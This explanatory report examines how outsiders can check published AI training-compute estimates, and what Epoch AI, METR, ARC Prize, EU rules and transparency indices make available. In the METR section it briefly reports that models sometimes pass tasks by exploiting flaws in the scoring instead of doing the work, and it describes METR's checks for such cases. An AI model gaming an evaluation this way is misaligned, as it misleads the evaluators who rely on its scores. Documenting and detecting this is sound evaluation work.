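Comparing the compute a model would need with the hardware available would have cast doubt on the rumour that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters. In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI. *GPT-4 Predictions* assumes that such a machine used A100 chips and that each delivers about 150 trillion FLOP/s in practice. Training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters on only as much data as GPT-3 had would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly four years on the whole machine. With the amount of data the Chinchilla rule recommends, it would have taken about 25,000 years.

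The same check casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek eventually reported about 147,000 chip-hours for all of R1's training on top of V3. At a 16-bit peak of about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, that allows at most 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than the 6.1 × 10²³ that Epoch had estimated for the main stage of reinforcement learning alone. Using 8-bit arithmetic would raise the limit to about 10²⁴, so the estimate isn't strictly impossible, but it would require a utilisation of 58%, far above the 23% that Epoch had assumed. A reader could therefore have suspected the estimate from the chip-hours, without knowing the number of answers per step.

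Forecasters can also use hardware to roughly estimate a model's training compute before its release. *GPT-4 Predictions* assumed 2,000 to 15,000 A100s running for one to six months and reached a median of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch's later figure for GPT-4 is 3.7 times as high. One commenter had warned that OpenAI might have more than 15,000 GPUs, and the leaked details gave about 25,000.

An entry can pass this check and still be wrong by a factor of three or so, since utilisations of 20% and 60% are both believable. For most closed models, the number of chips is also a guess.

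### Looking for figures that don't fit

A reviewer can measure how far an entry lies from the trend:

distance in standard deviations = (log₁₀ of the figure − log₁₀ of the trend) ÷ scatter around the trend

This check works better when the data scatter less around the trend line. The scatter in the 2022 dataset is 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so only about one in ten tenfold errors lands more than two standard deviations from the line. The 16 largest models in the same study scattered by only about 0.4 OOM. For those models, a tenfold error is 2.5 standard deviations, and about 69% of such errors would land beyond the two-standard-deviation threshold.

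The test also often flags correct figures for unusual projects. Deleting everything far from the trend would therefore make the trend look more certain than it is. Dataset maintainers should reread the source of each outlier and change the figure only if they find a mistake there.

People who know how figures should relate to one another can catch mistakes that look ordinary on a chart. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task its author wrote for HCAST, the largest of the task sets behind METR's time horizons. METR's dataset lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours. The hard version shouldn't be shorter than the easy one, so at least one of these lengths must be wrong, and the ratio between them is off by a factor of at least 1.8. Both lengths are normal for METR's long tasks, so nobody would have noticed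 either as an outlier.

The contributor also describes a problem that this kind of check can't solve. METR would assign about the same length to a task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and one that takes them 1 to 100, if it managed to time both. This is probably because METR counts only successful attempts, and few people keep going for 100 hours.

### Comparing old and new copies

Comparing dated copies of a dataset shows which entries its maintainer has revised. This involves matching the models by name, converting figures to the same units, and listing every figure whose logarithm has changed by more than about 0.5.

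Our World in Data keeps archived versions of its charts, which makes it fairly easy to compare figures across versions, but the units can differ. *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain*, archived on 22 September 2025, measures compute in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP), while the version archived on 27 November 2026 uses FLOP. GPT-4 would appear as 2.1 × 10¹⁰ in the first file and 2.1 × 10²⁵ in the second. Someone who merged the files without converting the units would introduce an error of 15 orders of magnitude, though an error that large would be easy to notice.

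A citation needs the retrieval date to identify the version of the data, because both versions have the same "last updated" date. Our World in Data gives 12 March 2025 on both pages, but it retrieved the data on 22 September 2025 for one and 26 November 2026 for the other.

A reader could notice Epoch AI's revisions to its figures for AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4.5 by comparing versions. Comparison also reveals that ARC Prize repriced o3, but only because Willison recorded the original cost before ARC Prize overwrote it. *GPT-4 Predictions* has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its author corrected the table in place and the comments are now the only record of the tenfold errors.

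Readers can't tell from a revision alone which value is right, or whether only the definition has changed, as it probably did for AlphaGo Zero. A wrong figure that has never been revised looks the same as a correct one.

### Plausible figures and the wait for disclosure

GPT-4's entry passes every test so far. The leaked details are consistent with one another, imply ordinary utilisation and put the model close to the trend.

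But if someone had invented the leak by choosing a believable total and working backwards to the chips and tokens, the entry would pass the check just as easily. Only independent information about the run, most obviously from OpenAI, could expose this kind of mistake.

When a developer publishes the details, outsiders can find large errors quickly. The errors in the R1 and carbon estimates were found this way. Outsiders can sometimes recover missing data themselves, as when they extracted data from a chart in the Chinchilla study to replicate it. But developers often disclose details late or not at all, and their own figures can also be wrong.

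AI systems may make the routine checks much cheaper. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well language models find errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. By February 2026 the best models found about 83% of the errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about 18 months earlier. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in a set of papers with one error each. The lowest cost of finding half the errors had fallen about 90-fold in a year.

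The detection rate doesn't include false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured separately, and a paper on public policy is different from a database of compute estimates. Still, checking the working behind each of Epoch's 1,429 compute figures is a similar task, and an AI-assisted review has already found many errors in FrontierMath that people had missed. Such a review should be good at finding lost decimal points, wrong units and misread papers. It would catch a false leak only if the leak contradicted itself or another source.

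### What the keepers of the datasets publish

How easily outsiders can check a figure depends on what the dataset's keeper makes public:

| Keeper | What readers can inspect | How corrections appear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, model data | Estimation notes and a confidence label for each entry, with the data free to download | New value in the database | Changelog has no corrected values |
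| Our World in Data | Reported and estimated compute in different colours, dated archives | New copy of Epoch's data, with the old one still in the archive | Inherits Epoch's errors |
| METR | Analysis code, raw data, and results from the old and new task suites | Dated entry in the update log | Most task texts are private |
| ARC Prize | Score and cost per task, footnotes on estimates, testing policy | New value on the leaderboard or results page | Old value can disappear |
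| Epoch AI, benchmarks | Definitions of five benchmarks it runs | New version of a benchmark, such as FrontierMath v2 | Runs not yet tied to exact versions of the code |

The estimation notes are the most useful part of Epoch AI's model data for finding mistakes, because they show where each number came from. Readers can report mistakes to an address Epoch provides. On its charts, Epoch puts a question mark next to models labeled Speculative to warn readers that the figure may come from a leak, from benchmark scores, or from a developer's vague statement, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. Anyone who makes a new chart from the downloaded data has to add the warning again.

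The changelog is less useful than its name suggests. In May 2026 Epoch AI's changelog had three entries:

- In June 2024, Epoch rewrote the documentation for the database's launch on its website and redefined the confidence labels.
- In May 2025, it rearranged the columns, clarified several fields and changed the formula for the power that training runs draw.
- In July 2025, it extended the documentation from notable models to all the models it records.

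None of the changelog entries gives both an old and a new value for any model. The new power formula, which allows for models trained before modern data centres, presumably changed the figures for a group of older models, but the changelog doesn't list them. A forecaster who used the database in 2024 has no simple way to find out which inputs have changed since, other than comparing copies.

Our World in Data uses colours to separate compute figures reported by the developer from estimates. Epoch AI may record several methods for one figure, and Our World in Data counts the figure as reported if any of them is "Reported". It counts all other figures as estimated, including those for a few models for which Epoch AI has recorded no method. The colours are a good guide to which figures have some support from the developer, but not to how accurate the figures are.

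METR gives the fullest account of its changes. Its update log has 17 entries from March 2025 to May 2026, nearly all of them about new models. In a one-line entry dated 3 March 2026, METR reported that it had corrected the regularisation mistake. It followed this with a long post in which it explained the mistake, compared the results before and after the correction, and looked for other mistakes. Because the data is public, outsiders can also find problems, as the HCAST contributor did.

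METR does some of its checking before publication. A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR searches for such cases with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to rescore them. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. An evaluation usually takes one to two weeks, although the attempts could in theory run in about a day. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat these checks because they can't see most of the tasks.

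ARC Prize marks unofficial results on its leaderboard as "preview" and warns that they may come from incomplete testing. If a model leaves some answers missing, ARC Prize counts them as wrong, so a low score may reflect a technical failure. Network errors may have similarly affected Grok 4's result on FrontierMath.

Epoch AI publishes the definitions of five benchmarks it runs and describes them as extremely close to the code it used. It plans to link each run to the exact version of the code. Until then, someone who gets a different score can't be sure whether the model, the settings or a small change in the code was responsible.

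In October 2026 Epoch AI announced Benchmark Reviews, a programme of audits intended to give readers one consistent source on the quality of benchmarks. It classifies each benchmark it has reviewed as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information to judge. The last category matters because a benchmark with no known errors may not have been checked. The verdicts apply to whole benchmarks, so forecasters still have to work out how much a benchmark's faults change a particular score.

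### What the law requires developers to disclose

Developers know their own chips, running times and token counts, so they could settle most disputes about compute. The European Union now requires some of them to calculate that compute carefully. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July, two weeks before the AI Act's duties for these models took effect.

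The European Commission lets providers estimate compute with either of the standard methods or another of their choice. Providers must believe, in their best judgement, that the estimate is accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure should lie between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵. This is much stricter than Epoch AI's most precise label, which allows a factor of three either way. The Commission also expects providers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty in the estimate.

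A provider who knows a dense model's parameter and token counts should usually be able to stay within the 30% margin by using the short formula. This is harder with the hardware method, because a provider who assumed 50% utilisation when the true value was 30% would report a figure 67% too high. Meeting the margin with this method therefore in effect requires measuring utilisation. The annex's own estimate for Model H, which assumes 50%, would probably not qualify.

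The rules on what to count matter more than the margin:

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluation and safety testing that doesn't improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merged or built on | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs taught this one |
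| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models |
| | Recomputing intermediate results to save memory |

Under this definition, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. AlphaGo Zero's total would therefore include its simulated games, making it closer to Epoch AI's old figure of over 10²³ FLOP than to the new one of 6.5 × 10²⁰. The Act's rules for general-purpose models wouldn't cover a Go program, but modern language models also learn from data that models generate. A figure calculated for the Commission could therefore differ from Epoch's by a large factor even if neither contains a mistake.

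Outside researchers will probably not see these figures, so the most accurate compute figures may never reach the public datasets. Providers of models above the threshold must notify the European Commission, which can also demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines. But the Commission promises to keep the data it obtains confidential to protect trade secrets. To qualify for the open-source exemptions, providers must publish the weights and describe the architecture, which lets anyone count the parameters, but the exemptions don't require them to publish the number of training tokens.

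Regulators also need to check what providers tell them. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, discusses how officials might verify both declared and undeclared training runs. It also notes that compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures and calls for standard methods.

US state law adds little public data. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so developers near the threshold have to estimate their compute, but they don't have to publish their estimates.

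### Are developers disclosing more or less?

Developers disclosed less in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly scorecard, found that the average score had dropped from 58 to 40 out of 100. Training compute and training data were among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

Part of the drop comes from changes in the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which gives the average as 41, explains that the 2025 edition has new questions and stricter standards for some old ones. It also scores four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine companies average about 49, so the four new ones account for roughly half of the drop.

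Stricter marking doesn't fully explain the rest of the drop in transparency scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. IBM, marked by the same new standards, rose to 95, the highest score in the index's history. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%.

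For compute estimates, the most discouraging results are those on basic facts about the models. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the category that includes a model's size and architecture. Open weights help only partly. DeepSeek and Alibaba release models that anyone can download and measure, but both companies scored in the bottom half, and a model file doesn't reveal how many tokens its developer trained it on.

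There is less evidence for 2026, but it supports the same conclusion. In Costa's audit of public records up to August, none of the closed systems released that year had a compute estimate.
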